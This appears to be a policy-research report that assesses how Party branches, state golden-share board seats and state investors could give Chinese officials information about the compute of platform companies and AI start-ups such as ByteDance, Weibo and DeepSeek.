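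The Party wants all of these things from private business, so the findings are reasonable evidence that it has influence, though how much is hard to say. Larger and older firms are more likely to have a branch and probably also more likely to insure their staff. An owner might also host a branch and sign proper contracts to please the local government, in which case the branch would not have caused the contracts.

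Using data from 2004 to 2015, Zheng, Xie and Yuan found that private firms with a Party organisation did less earnings management, which means choosing accounting methods to make profits look better than they are. This was especially true if the chief executive was a Party member.

Zhang and Liu studied listed private companies between 2013 and 2020 and found that profitability dropped after the state acquired more than 5% of the shares. They attribute this partly to the Party organisation that came with the state's investment, since the company might then employ people to work full time on Party affairs. The drop was steeper in companies that had not previously had a Party branch.

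In September 2023 a team of researchers visited four private companies in Guangdong province to see what Party branches do from week to week, which comparisons across thousands of firms can't show. The most elaborate Party organisation was at CVTE, an electronics manufacturer where about 1,700 of the 6,000 employees were Party members. Its Party secretary was also the company's chief strategic resources officer. The committee member responsible for discipline ran risk control, and the one responsible for recruiting members ran human resources.

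NetEase, a large internet company, had 1,331 Party members among 30,000 staff, or 4.4%. That is below the national average, which is surprising for a company that employs so many graduates. The Party secretary was one of twelve vice presidents, and senior managers had a strong say in who stood for election to the Party committee. Neither the chief executive nor any board member sat on the committee at CVTE or NetEase.

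Party organisations played a much smaller role in the two smaller firms. Lion TCR, a Singaporean biotechnology company with about 60 staff in Guangzhou, set up a Party committee because officials asked it to, and its chief executive called the committee's role symbolic. At Haoyuan, a family business that runs an eco-tourism resort, the Party secretary was the director of arts and decorations, and the family board made all the commercial decisions. But Haoyuan's founder belonged to the province's political advisory body and entertained local Party officials at the resort. Officials could ask the founder how the business was doing without going through the Party branch.

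The study covered only four companies in one province, and a local research institute arranged the access. The researchers could not record the interviews because the subject was too sensitive. NetEase's director of public affairs told them that the Party organisation had no influence on business decisions. That may well be true, but NetEase has American shareholders and would have strong reason to tell foreign visitors the same thing if it were false.

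Almén and Carlsson's interviews with representatives of Swedish companies in China have the same difficulty. The managers described Party activities as an internal matter for the members that did not affect the business. A foreign manager outside the Party is well placed to notice if a branch tries to block a decision, but might never find out what its members tell the district office.

### Control or a show of loyalty

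Some scholars conclude from this material that Party organisations are an increasingly strong instrument of control. Others conclude that they are mostly symbolic and benefit both sides, because the Party can show that it is present everywhere and the owner earns official goodwill.

The way branches are formed favours the first picture. In one prefecture of Hebei province, officials tried to set up Party organisations in 360 private companies. Only nine owners volunteered, and officials had to persuade the rest. Companies without a Party presence could not get government approvals, such as the registration of a new firm. When a Japanese company in Dalian was reluctant, officials sent Party members to apply for jobs there.

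The Party has also tried to stop owners from taking control of the branches. Authorities in Wenzhou and Ningbo refuse to approve a branch if more than half of its members come from one family. Nationally, an estimated 671,000 people left the Party in 2017, more than in any other year since Mao's death, as the Party disciplined members who put other loyalties first or did too little.

Colin Hawes, a legal scholar whom Almén and Carlsson cite, argues that the presence of a Party branch in a firm does not prove that the Party controls it. Like Doyon, he points to the members' dependence on their employer, and he adds that the entrepreneur may benefit from the relationship more than the Party does. In Weihai, a coastal city in Shandong, 47% of the Party branches in private firms received all of their funding from the firm, and another 32% received a large part of it.

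By the Organisation Department's figures, 64% of the secretaries of Party committees in private firms held senior management posts in 2021. Since most secretaries come from the company's own staff, this more often means that an existing manager has taken on a Party title than that the Party has placed its own representative in senior management.

The two pictures are easier to reconcile than they appear, because they describe different moments. Officials can be very forceful when they set up a branch and then pay it little attention. A growing number of branches shows that the Party can get into companies, but it is poor evidence that the average branch does more than it used to. The wording of the charter clauses is mostly symbolic, which suggests that most owners have given up little.

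A quiet branch may become more active, though. One of Almén and Carlsson's interviewees thought a company's Party organisation would probably expand suddenly if the company began to develop something the Party considered critical. This is one interviewee's prediction, but it is much more relevant to an AI laboratory than to a resort.

### What the research shows about information

Researchers usually study what they can look up, such as a charter clause, a labour contract or a profit figure. A conversation between a branch secretary and a district official leaves no public record, so this research is much better at detecting the Party's influence on a company than what the Party learns from the company.

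Zheng, Xie and Yuan compare the Party organisation in a private firm to a "nerve ending" that must "report regularly" to the Party body above it, and they use this to explain why companies with branches manipulate their earnings less. But they measured the companies' accounts, not the reporting. Companies with branches might manipulate earnings less because the branches alert officials to dubious figures, because a chief executive who belongs to the Party fears its discipline, or because honest firms are more willing to host branches. The finding makes regular reporting more plausible, but it does not show that it happens or what the reports contain.

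The flow of information from the Party to companies is easier to document than the reverse. Branches pass on government policy through study sessions, and the studies of insurance and social responsibility suggest that companies absorb some of it. Supporters of Party organisations in foreign companies recommend them as a way for managers to understand what the government wants. NetEase formed a team to check its news pages during the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022. The team, guided by the Party committee, made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising.

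CVTE's Party secretary also spoke of building information channels, called a "red supply chain", between the company's own Party committees and branches. The examples were joint events and study sessions. A secretary with a good network of this kind would hear a lot about the company, but nothing in the description of the scheme indicates that this information is passed outside the company.

When the Party first moved into private firms, it was losing track of its own members. In 1999 about 20,000 Party members in Shenzhen, 14% of the city's total, had no contact with the Party. In 1996 city officials had discovered an irregular and unusually large Party branch at Huawei, which they did not turn into a proper committee until 2000. The Organisation Department had overlooked a large group of Party members at one of the city's best-known technology firms, so it probably knew little about the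 firm's engineering.

The Party has since adopted apps that make it easier for organisers to follow members' activities, find inactive branches and receive complaints. A complaint could in principle mention smuggled chips, but the routine data are about members' attendance and study.

Some evidence suggests that branches help regulators who want something specific. Local authorities have found them useful for collecting taxes, and tax and environmental offices keep in touch with them. For years, Party committees attached to the market regulator supervised many of the branches in private firms and shared staff with it, so the regulator could hear about problems in boardrooms and on factory floors. The social work departments now coordinate this work. If the regulator's committees have lost their role in practice, the branches are now further from an agency that understands business.

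A direct test of reporting would have to compare what officials knew with what was true. Researchers might pick 50 start-ups with active branches and 50 without, ask district officials how many chips each one had rented, and later check the answers against the contracts. If the officials answered much more accurately for the first group, the branches would be the likely reason. Neither the officials nor the start-ups have much to gain from taking part.

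### From ordinary firms to AI companies

Of the four Guangdong companies, NetEase is the best guide to the platform companies. It is a large internet business listed in New York and Hong Kong, so it avoided the wave of charter amendments on the mainland, as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also could. Its Party committee is close to senior management but has no seat on the board. The only thing the committee demonstrably monitored was published content. At a company that runs a chatbot, the equivalent would be the chatbot's answers on political subjects, which the committee could review without knowing how many chips were used to produce them.

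The AI start-ups do not closely resemble any of the four. They are about as small as Haoyuan or Lion TCR, but the state cares far more about their products. They also acquire Party members through ordinary hiring. Of the 2.086 million people who joined the Party in 2025, 822,000 were students and only 281,000 were technical staff in companies and other organisations, according to the Organisation Department's bulletin. A laboratory that hires mainly from good universities will therefore take on some researchers who are already members, whatever the founder thinks of the Party.

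Ties to state-owned companies may matter more than size. Kasper Ingeman Beck, a specialist in Chinese corporate governance, told Almén and Carlsson that only a minority of private firms require the board to consult the Party organisation before major strategic decisions. These tend to be large firms that work with state-owned enterprises or operate in industries with many of them. A start-up that trains its models on a state telecoms operator's servers and sells the models to state banks might move towards requiring such consultation, while one that earns its money from foreign app users would have less reason to.

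The data are also dated. They end in 2015 for the study of earnings management, in 2018 for the main charter study and in 2022 for the later count of charter clauses. The Guangdong interviews were held in September 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models a matter of national pride. Party officials may now pay much closer attention to AI laboratories than they paid to any of the companies in these studies.

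Even with newer data, findings about Party branches' influence on firms would apply to AI firms better than any conclusion about what the branches learn. A branch can spend two years persuading an owner to insure the staff, and anyone can check whether it worked. A plan to rent chips is secret and soon out of date, so a branch that is very good at persuading owners could still be useless for learning about such plans.

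Comparing firms with and without Party organisations does not work for the largest companies, because more than nine in ten have one and researchers have hardly any similar companies to compare them with. Beck told Almén and Carlsson that once a company reaches a certain size, the Party and the company's managers talk continuously. The comparison would miss anything officials learn this way, for example if they heard about Alibaba's next data centre over lunch with the people building it.

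## One-per-cent state stakes and board seats in platform companies

A few platform companies have a director who represents the state and is entitled to read board papers. The seat usually comes with a golden share, which officials call a special management share. The government devised these stakes for news and video businesses. This matters for compute because it determined which company in each group the state bought into.

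### A share designed for news

The idea dates from 2013, when the leadership wanted to let private money into state media without losing control of the outlets. Laura He's *China still wants to control Big Tech. It's just pulling different strings* describes how officials later used the same arrangement in private companies that ran news and video apps.

In spring 2016, regulators circulated a draft asking internet companies for a 1% stake and a board seat. In return, companies would get licences to carry news, according to people the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted that May. The state's representatives could monitor and block content, but would take no dividends and stay out of other business decisions. *Govt mulls new ways to oversee video websites* (Ding, 2016) reported that the media regulator had its own plan, under which each video site would sell a stake of 1% to 10% to state-owned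 firms. The media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article that The Irish Times carried in January 2023.

A single sentence in Article 6 of the May 2017 internet news rules gave special management shares a legal basis. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), it applies the shares to news providers "meeting conditions" and leaves the details to the CAC. It therefore does not cover every provider, although *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief from the American corporate-data company Sayari, treats it as an order to all of them. The rules cover only news services, so they give the CAC no basis for demanding a stake in a company merely because it trains models.

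Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms* described the first two deals in October 2017. The website of the People's Daily agreed to pay 7.2 million yuan for 1.5% of Tiexue, which ran a nationalist military site, and to review everything the site published. Beijing's internet regulator and a fund set up by the CAC and the finance ministry paid 70 million yuan for 1% of the news app Yidian Zixun. A mid-level official then worked from Yidian's office and could veto editorial decisions. Someone who works in a company's office every day can learn much more about it than a director who visits four times a year, though the official's job at Yidian was to monitor the news.

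Both companies were small. A 1% stake in Tencent itself would have cost more than $4 billion at the time, which was partly why some companies expected the plan to fail. The state later avoided this expense by buying stakes in subsidiaries.

### ByteDance's third director

On 30 April 2021, ByteDance's main operating company in China, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold a 1% stake to WangTouZhongWen, an investor owned by three state bodies. Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) reported the deal that August. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*, a subsidiary of the CAC's China Internet Investment Fund owns 40% of the investor, while a Beijing city fund and a company under the state broadcaster own 30% each. The CAC fund therefore indirectly holds at most 0.4% of the ByteDance unit (40%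 × 1%).

The investor paid 2 million yuan, a price that evidently had little to do with what the unit was worth. The unit had just raised its registered capital, the amount its owners commit to put in, from 10 million to 200 million yuan, and the price was 1% of the new figure. In 2017 the price of a stake in Yidian, a modest news app, had implied that Yidian was worth 7 billion yuan. That is 35 times the value implied for the unit, which held licences for Douyin, China's most popular short-video app.

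The investor paid 2 million yuan and got the right to nominate one of three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The Financial Times saw the unit's charter, which gives Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote Wu on some of these matters, but Wu has much more power over content. The company needs Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss its editor in chief, and Wu can chair the content safety committee or pick the person who does. The board must meet at least once a quarter and whenever Wu proposes a meeting.

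A director who loses the vote on an investment plan has still read the plan, so being outvoted limits a director's influence more than their access to information. Wu also has more reason to report than most Party secretaries inside companies, who depend on the founder for their jobs. If Wu reports to the CAC, the information doesn't have to pass through a district Party office.

It is more doubtful that Wu would understand the information. Wu's earlier work included touring companies to lead study sessions on the Party and Xi Jinping, which would have done little to prepare Wu to judge matters such as a server order. The seat may also duplicate an existing channel, since Sayari shows Wu joining Zhang Fuping, who was both ByteDance's Party secretary and its editor in chief.

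### The other stakes, and which still stand

Alibaba has sold two such stakes. On 4 January 2023 a vehicle of the CAC's fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, whose businesses include the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. A director named Zhou Mo joined the unit's board, and a mid-level CAC official has the same name. According to Asia Fund Managers, a vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of Youku Film and Television in Shanghai and put one of the group's executives, Jin Jun, on the board.

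Tencent negotiated for longer. Regulators had raised the idea of taking a stake by 2017, and in early 2023 Tencent was pushing for an investor from its home city of Shenzhen instead of the CAC's fund. It seems to have failed, as another vehicle of the same fund paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of a Tencent subsidiary, Shenzhen Yayue Technology, in October 2023, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short video, sold 1% of its key mainland company to Beijing's city broadcaster in 2022.

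The Weibo stake is the best documented, because Weibo, a social media company similar to X, describes it every year to American investors. WangTouTongDa bought 1% of an operating company called Weimeng for 10.7 million yuan in April 2020, and Weibo's April 2026 annual report, *Form 20-F*, shows that it still holds the stake. Weibo calls WangTouTongDa a third-party minority stakeholder. Sayari traces WangTouTongDa to the CAC's fund.

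| Group | Company with the 1% state holding | Acquired | Latest public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Weimeng | April 2020 | April 2026, Weibo |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | April 2021 | February 2024, Sayari |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | 2022 | February 2024, Sayari |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | January 2023 | February 2024, Sayari |
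| Alibaba | Youku Film and Television | By January 2023 | January 2023, Asia Fund Managers |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue | October 2023 | February 2024, Sayari |

Only the Weibo stake is certain to have lasted into 2026. The investors probably still hold the others, because they bought them for the rights attached and would gain almost nothing by selling. New stakes could easily go unnoticed because Chinese company records don't identify golden shares. Outsiders look instead for a 1% holder with state owners and a new director from a regulator or a broadcaster.

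In September 2026 the national AI investment fund agreed to invest in Beijing Kling Technology, which makes Kuaishou's video-generating model, as part of a 1.4 billion yuan deal (TechNode, *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment*, 2026). Unlike the one-per-cent stakes, this looks like real investment, as in the cases where state funds have backed AI start-ups, because the whole deal is 700 times what the state paid for its share of ByteDance's unit. Beijing Kling Technology is also a separate company from the one in which the broadcaster holds 1%.

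### What a shareholder and a director may see

All six companies in the table are limited liability companies, so even a 1% stake gives its holder the right to inspect company records. Article 57 of the Company Law, as in force since July 2024, lets any shareholder of such a company read and copy its charter, board resolutions and financial reports. A shareholder who explains the purpose in writing can also inspect the account books and supporting vouchers, such as invoices, or send an accounting firm to do it. In a joint-stock company, the form required for a mainland listing, a shareholder must normally have held 3% for 180 days before seeing the books.

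The company can refuse if it reasonably suspects an improper purpose that could harm it, and the shareholder can then go to court. ByteDance seems very unlikely to use this defence against its own regulator's fund. The right covers wholly owned subsidiaries but not parent or sister companies.

The law gives directors no similar list of documents. They get access mostly because the board decides a company's business and investment plans, and a director can hardly vote on a plan without seeing it. Article 181 forbids directors to disclose company secrets without permission. A director who told the CAC about an unannounced chip purchase might break this rule, though few companies would sue over it.

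Investors can also negotiate for further rights. At Weimeng, the state investor may appoint one of three directors and veto certain content decisions and some future financings. The financing veto could matter for an AI developer, which would have to tell the investor how much it wanted to raise, and probably why, before it bought any chips.

### From the accounts to a chip count

The more detailed these board papers are, the more they disclose about compute. Suppose a board paper includes a request for 2 billion yuan to buy AI servers. If each chip costs between 150,000 and 250,000 yuan once installed, the money would buy between 8,000 and about 13,000 chips. A director could easily work this out, and would know about the purchase months before any official survey recorded the machines.

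The vouchers would be more precise, since an invoice normally gives the product, quantity and delivery date. Large cloud contracts and long leases on data-centre space would also produce invoices naming the supplier. An inspector could compare these with the supplier's declarations to MIIT. But a middleman who sells smuggled chips has a strong incentive to describe them as ordinary servers, and the buyer has no reason to object.

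Summary accounts are much less informative. ByteDance's net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) attributed this to heavy spending on AI, but Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, said the fall came mainly from changes in the cost of preferred stock and options. A reader cannot tell from the headline figures whether AI spending caused the drop, let alone how many chips ByteDance bought.

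Accounts also reveal little about how a company uses its chips. Electricity and cloud bills would rise during a large training run, but also during a surge of users. Quarterly board meetings are an unreliable guide to timing, since a 90-day run could begin just after one and finish before the next. Wu can call an extra meeting, but would need some reason to think it worthwhile. The board would see test scores and failed experiments only if management chose to present them.

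### Which company buys the chips

A state director sees the papers of one legal entity, but a large internet group contains many. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses and bans it in online news. A group with foreign shareholders therefore typically has a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which controls a Chinese-owned licence holder through contracts. The state bought into the companies that hold licences because it wanted a say over what they publish under those licences.

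Weibo is the clearest example of how the work is divided. Weimeng holds the licence to provide internet content. A separate company, Weibo Technology, supplies technical services to Weimeng and the group's other licence-holding companies, and charged them $652 million in 2025. Weibo Technology can consider its costs, planned capital spending and business strategy when it sets its fee. The state-appointed director at Weimeng would see the bill. If Weibo Technology also orders the servers, the director would have no right to see those orders, and the CAC's fund owns no shares in Weibo Technology that would let it ask for them.

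A state stake in one company may reveal little about its sister companies. In 2021 and 2022 the market regulator fined another Weibo company, Weimeng Chuangke, which holds the group's investments, three times for allegedly failing to report deals in advance. The CAC's fund was already a shareholder in its sister company, Weimeng. This is only weak evidence, since the deals may have predated the stake and the regulator did eventually find them.

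ByteDance negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing unit rather than in ByteDance Ltd., the holding company that raises most of its money. ByteDance says the unit has "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". It had strong reasons to stress the separation, because American politicians were attacking TikTok over its links to Beijing. Still, if an overseas subsidiary rents servers in Malaysia, the contract need not go before the unit's board or appear in its accounts.

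ByteDance's statements about the unit don't identify who buys its chips inside China. The state investor can ask for the buyer's books, including the invoices, if the buyer is a wholly owned subsidiary of the unit, but it has no such right if the buyer is a sister company.

At Alibaba, the golden share is further removed from the AI business. The arm that has it brought in around 4% of group revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. Alibaba's May 2026 letter to shareholders describes its AI business as a combination of chips from its subsidiary T-Head, its cloud division's data centres and its Qwen models. A director of the company behind Youku might learn what Youku pays for cloud services, but would have no particular reason to see how many chips the cloud division had ordered.

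### Whether the stakes amount to control

Many observers see these stakes as state control. Sayari argues that golden shares can give the government power over content and major investment decisions, and could spread to other industries. Alex Capri of the Hinrich Foundation, a trade-research body, told Laura He that the aim was to place the Party inside the "nerve-centers" of internet content companies, where it could watch and censor. ByteDance's charter supports part of this view. Under the 2016 plan, the state was supposed to stay out of business decisions, but five years later a state director had a say over investment plans and executives' pay.

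Others think the stakes are mostly a way to control what people read and watch. Two people involved in the Alibaba purchase told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at Youku and UCWeb. Kuaishou said in 2022 that its state shareholder had no veto over its business. Companies also stood to gain, and Yidian agreed to its deal to secure video licences. A company that wants to reassure foreign investors will naturally prefer this explanation, but it fits the pattern of purchases well. The state bought into video, news and social media companies, and the powers Wu is known to have without winning a vote all concern content, except the power to call board meetings.

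The content view better explains why the state bought the stakes, but it leaves open how officials might use them now. In early 2023, analysts quoted by The Edge Singapore speculated that the holdings could help the government obtain important data, but noted that nobody knew how it would use the holdings. Sayari found the same few names among the managers of several CAC vehicles. One of them, Yang Zhao, had ties to the vehicles for Weibo, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These people are in a position to share what they learn and compare companies that keep secrets from one another, but the records don't show whether they do.

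### A stake did not prevent an inspection

Before 2021, the CAC's own fund had invested in Full Truck Alliance, which runs an app that matches lorry drivers with cargo. In 2021 the CAC nevertheless placed the company under a data-security review. It also reviewed the ride-hailing company Didi that year, and officials inspected Didi on site.

Perhaps the fund had learned too little to satisfy the regulator. It may not have had a board seat, since Bloomberg noted that state investors in technology companies rarely got one. The fund's managers may also have known a good deal that never reached the officials responsible for data security. But a regulator can have reasons to review a company it already understands well, because a review lets it demand answers, order changes and put pressure on the company in a way that a minority shareholder cannot.

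The case therefore can't show how much the fund knew, but it does show that the CAC did not accept its own investment as a substitute for a review. In 2021, Feng Chucheng, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, similarly argued that a state-backed investor would not remove the obstacles to a ByteDance stock-market listing while officials still worried about the company's data. If the CAC urgently wanted to know how many Nvidia chips ByteDance owned, it would probably ask ByteDance's managers before asking Wu to look through the unit's invoices.

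## State investors in the AI start-ups

The state paid 2 million yuan for its stake in ByteDance's unit and got a director on its board. State investors in the AI start-ups have paid thousands of times more, mostly for a share of the returns and with fewer rights. DeepSeek is the most useful case because it raised money twice in 2026 on terms that differed sharply between investors.

### DeepSeek's June round

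DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money for its first three years. It began looking for investors in April 2026 and closed a round of about 50 billion yuan in June. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, puts the company's valuation at about 400 billion yuan. Liang was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan, although people had expected the state's big chip fund to lead the round.

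Read's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* summarises the terms that The Information, an American technology publication, obtained from people familiar with the deal. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes in DeepSeek and agreed not to sell for five years. In return, they would receive "privileged financial information" and could invest early in later rounds, which is common in venture capital.

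The National AI Industry Investment Fund was the exception. It put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and accepted no lock-up. In July the company registry listed the fund with about 0.28% of DeepSeek's operating company and Liang's partnership with 8.52%, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). After investing in DeepSeek, the fund also agreed to invest in Kuaishou's Kling.

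DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms, and many of the Chinese articles describing them draw on The Information's report, so the number of articles adds little certainty. The registry independently supports one important part of the account by listing the AI fund, but not Tencent, for example, as a direct shareholder.

There is less evidence on board seats. Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) and DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* both say that outside investors other than the AI fund got no board seats, but neither says the fund got one. Both also say Liang holds 100% of the votes, which can't be exactly right if the fund votes too.

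Huxiu also reports that the deal gave the state's investor alone a vote on compute. If DeepSeek needed the fund's vote to buy chips, it would have to show the fund its plans. But the claim is too poorly supported to rely on. It appears in a brief summary above the article, with no explanation of how such a vote would work, and the article itself warns that its sources disagree about the terms. Read mentions only ordinary voting rights.

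The fund's direct stake may also have an administrative explanation. A state investor interviewed for *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (Ye, 2026) thought the stake expressed the will of the state. According to the article's fuller text, the investor added that a state fund that exercises its own shareholder rights is easier to defend in a later audit. Another state investor stayed out of the next round because its requirements did not allow it to invest through that kind of indirect structure. The fund might therefore have insisted on a direct holding even if it had no wish to look at DeepSeek's books.

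### The October round

DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan in October, twice as much as in June. State investors supplied roughly 27% of it, up from 2% in June, according to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology site that summarized The Information's figures. The AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan.

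The registry published the investors' names in November. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (Yang Xiaoxiao, 2026) lists 31 new partners in a second investment vehicle and the percentage each contributed. The two telecoms operators, CITIC Securities and the funds linked to China Life, CICC and the chipmaker SMIC together account for about 26.5% of the vehicle, which is close to the reported state share.

These investors have put in far more than the AI fund has, but Liang kept control of their investment vehicle. Its managing partner is a company in which Liang holds 99%. IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that the outside partners receive economic returns but not control, and that Liang's direct and indirect stake is about 67.42% after the round. Press accounts of the October round mention no new board seats.

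The AI fund probably invested directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan, so the new capital is 17.4% of the total. The vehicle holds 17.3%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. That leaves about 0.1%, close to the 0.16% that 1 billion yuan would buy at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion. Added to the fund's diluted June stake, this would give it about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

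Investors in this round learned little about DeepSeek. A person familiar with the deal told Yang Xiaoxiao that participants received few documents, and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek was more demanding of its investors. In June, Liang's team asked to check the identity of every partner behind the investing funds, according to Synced's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*. In October, the team turned down an investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in.

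Liang spoke to investors at an online meeting in May. One source told Jiang that Liang said DeepSeek was interested only in doing whatever would make its models more intelligent. This implied that DeepSeek intended to keep training large models, which investors presumably already knew.

Officials may have learned more from the size of the round. Two people told The Information that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising, and that this was one reason DeepSeek doubled its target. At the higher price, 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 5,550 servers, or 44,000 chips, compared with 56,000 chips at the earlier price. These are upper limits on what the October money could buy, since DeepSeek also has to pay for staff, buildings and electricity, and may prefer to rent or to use Chinese chips. Officials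 could make the same estimate from the financial press without a shareholder's help.

### China Mobile's 1.3%

China Mobile contributed 7.65% of a vehicle that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two gives its look-through stake:

0.0765 × 0.173 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%

The same calculation gives China Telecom about 0.5%. China Mobile has roughly three times the AI fund's economic interest in DeepSeek, even if the fund's stake has grown to 0.4%.

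China Mobile almost certainly has weaker rights to information, however. The legal right to inspect a company's books belongs to its shareholders, and DeepSeek's shareholder is the vehicle. Liang controls both companies, so he would be on both sides of any request for records such as DeepSeek's server invoices. As a partner, China Mobile can normally expect to see the vehicle's own accounts, which would show little beyond a holding in DeepSeek. Any further access would depend on its contract, and the terms reported for the June investors covered only financial information.

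Look-through stakes, calculated by multiplying the shareholdings at each layer of ownership, show who would profit if DeepSeek's value rose. They reveal very little about who has access to information, because the calculation leaves out who manages each layer. Securities Times' *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) gives some extreme examples from the June round. By-Health, a vitamin maker, announced a look-through stake of 0.04%, and Korrun, a luggage maker, announced 0.0114%. Several of China's largest state banks hold an interest through a national green development fund, but they are very unlikely to learn about DeepSeek's next training run that way.

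### Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax

In *Built and Owned* (2026), the data firm WireScreen traced the owners of five start-ups through Chinese company filings on 6 August 2026. The registry lists 13 direct shareholders for Moonshot, none of them a government body. The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8%, and the other shareholders include Tencent and several investment partnerships.

WireScreen traced the investors behind those shareholders and found 18 government bodies with a combined look-through stake of 18.1%. The national pension reserve, run by the National Council for Social Security Fund, holds 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, the central agency that oversees state-owned enterprises has 1.3%, and the city of Yangzhou has 1%. The smallest stakes are about 0.1%.

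The total depends on what counts as the state. WireScreen's 18.1% excludes the holdings of state enterprises (4.5%), government guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%). Under this definition, China Mobile's money in DeepSeek might not count as a government holding, whereas The Information included it in the 27%. Ranking the two companies by these figures would therefore be a mistake.

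The state's 18.1% share of Moonshot also applies only to its mainland operating company. Venture investors and founders in such groups usually hold their shares in a holding company abroad, which Chinese filings don't cover. The state's share of the whole group could therefore be considerably smaller.

Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University's computer-science department. Government bodies hold 4.9% of the company, and the university holds another 3.5%. WireScreen attributes the 4.9% to Zhipu's listing prospectus in one place, but elsewhere says it calculated every percentage itself except the control figure, which is the 30.2% held by eight shareholders who have agreed to act together. Tsinghua is a state university, but it probably learns more about the company's research through its professors' friendships with Zhipu's founders than through its shares.

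State investment vehicles from Shanghai, StepFun's home city, joined the company's January 2026 funding round, as did Pudong Venture Capital and China Life. In August, WireScreen had no percentages for their stakes because StepFun had become a joint-stock company in April and its new share register was not yet available. Shanghai also surveys computing centres and subsidises rented compute. Officials could in principle compare what StepFun tells the city's investors with what it writes on a subsidy form, but they would first have to share the papers.

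WireScreen lists no government holding in MiniMax. Alibaba was the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%, and Tencent also had a stake. MiniMax's parent company is registered abroad and listed in Hong Kong, so its ownership figures cover the whole group.

| Start-up | State holding | Date | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI fund, 0.28%, direct | July 2026 | Company registry |
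| DeepSeek | China Mobile, about 1.3%, and China Telecom, about 0.5%, through a vehicle | November 2026 | Multiplied from registry data |
| Moonshot | 18 government bodies, 18.1%, through funds | August 2026 | WireScreen's calculation |
| Zhipu | Government bodies, 4.9%; Tsinghua University, 3.5% | August 2026 | Prospectus for Tsinghua; prospectus or WireScreen's calculation for the 4.9% |
| StepFun | Shanghai state investors and China Life, percentages unknown | January 2026 | WireScreen |
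| MiniMax | None given | August 2026 | WireScreen |

### What a stock-market listing adds

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Companies listed there must publish a prospectus and then regular accounts. Officials can therefore read about the two companies' finances in public documents, and a small state shareholding gives them no additional financial information.

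Such documents show more about a company's past spending than about its plans. Suppose a developer reports that it paid 1.5 billion yuan for rented compute last year. That would cover an average of 15,000 chips at 100,000 yuan per chip per year, or 25,000 at 60,000 yuan. The contracts might also have ended by the time the accounts came out. A prospectus explains how the company plans to spend the money it raises, but a line such as "computing infrastructure" could cover almost any computing purchase.

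DeepSeek may soon have to publish a prospectus too. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market and plans to begin the process before the end of 2026, according to Yang Xiaoxiao. The exchange's reviewers can send an applicant written questions, including about its suppliers, and the applicant must answer them. None of the October investors is known to have obtained a similar formal right to answers.

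CITIC Securities' investment arm contributed 7.65% of the October vehicle, the same as China Mobile, and the firm's bankers would have to examine DeepSeek's main contracts before the listing. CITIC could easily learn more about DeepSeek's chips from that work than from an investment of around 8 billion yuan. But the bankers owe their client confidentiality, and they examine the contracts to satisfy the exchange. The process would not require them to tell MIIT about a planned training run.

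A listing could also weaken the AI fund's position. To list in Shanghai, DeepSeek's operating company must become a joint-stock company, in which shareholders normally need a 3% stake to inspect the books. The public would gain a prospectus, but the fund, with a stake of around 0.4%, would lose its automatic right to ask for DeepSeek's invoices. It would keep any stronger rights it had negotiated by contract if the exchange allowed them to continue after the listing.

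### The pension reserve

According to WireScreen's figures, the pension reserve has the largest single government stake in Moonshot, but it is probably among the state investors least likely to learn anything about the company's compute. It invests through funds, which pass on less detail than they receive. For example, Moonshot's founder might tell a fund manager that the company will spend 1.2 billion yuan on a new cluster. The manager's quarterly letter might then mention "continued investment in research", and the pension reserve would record the new valuation alongside those of its other holdings.

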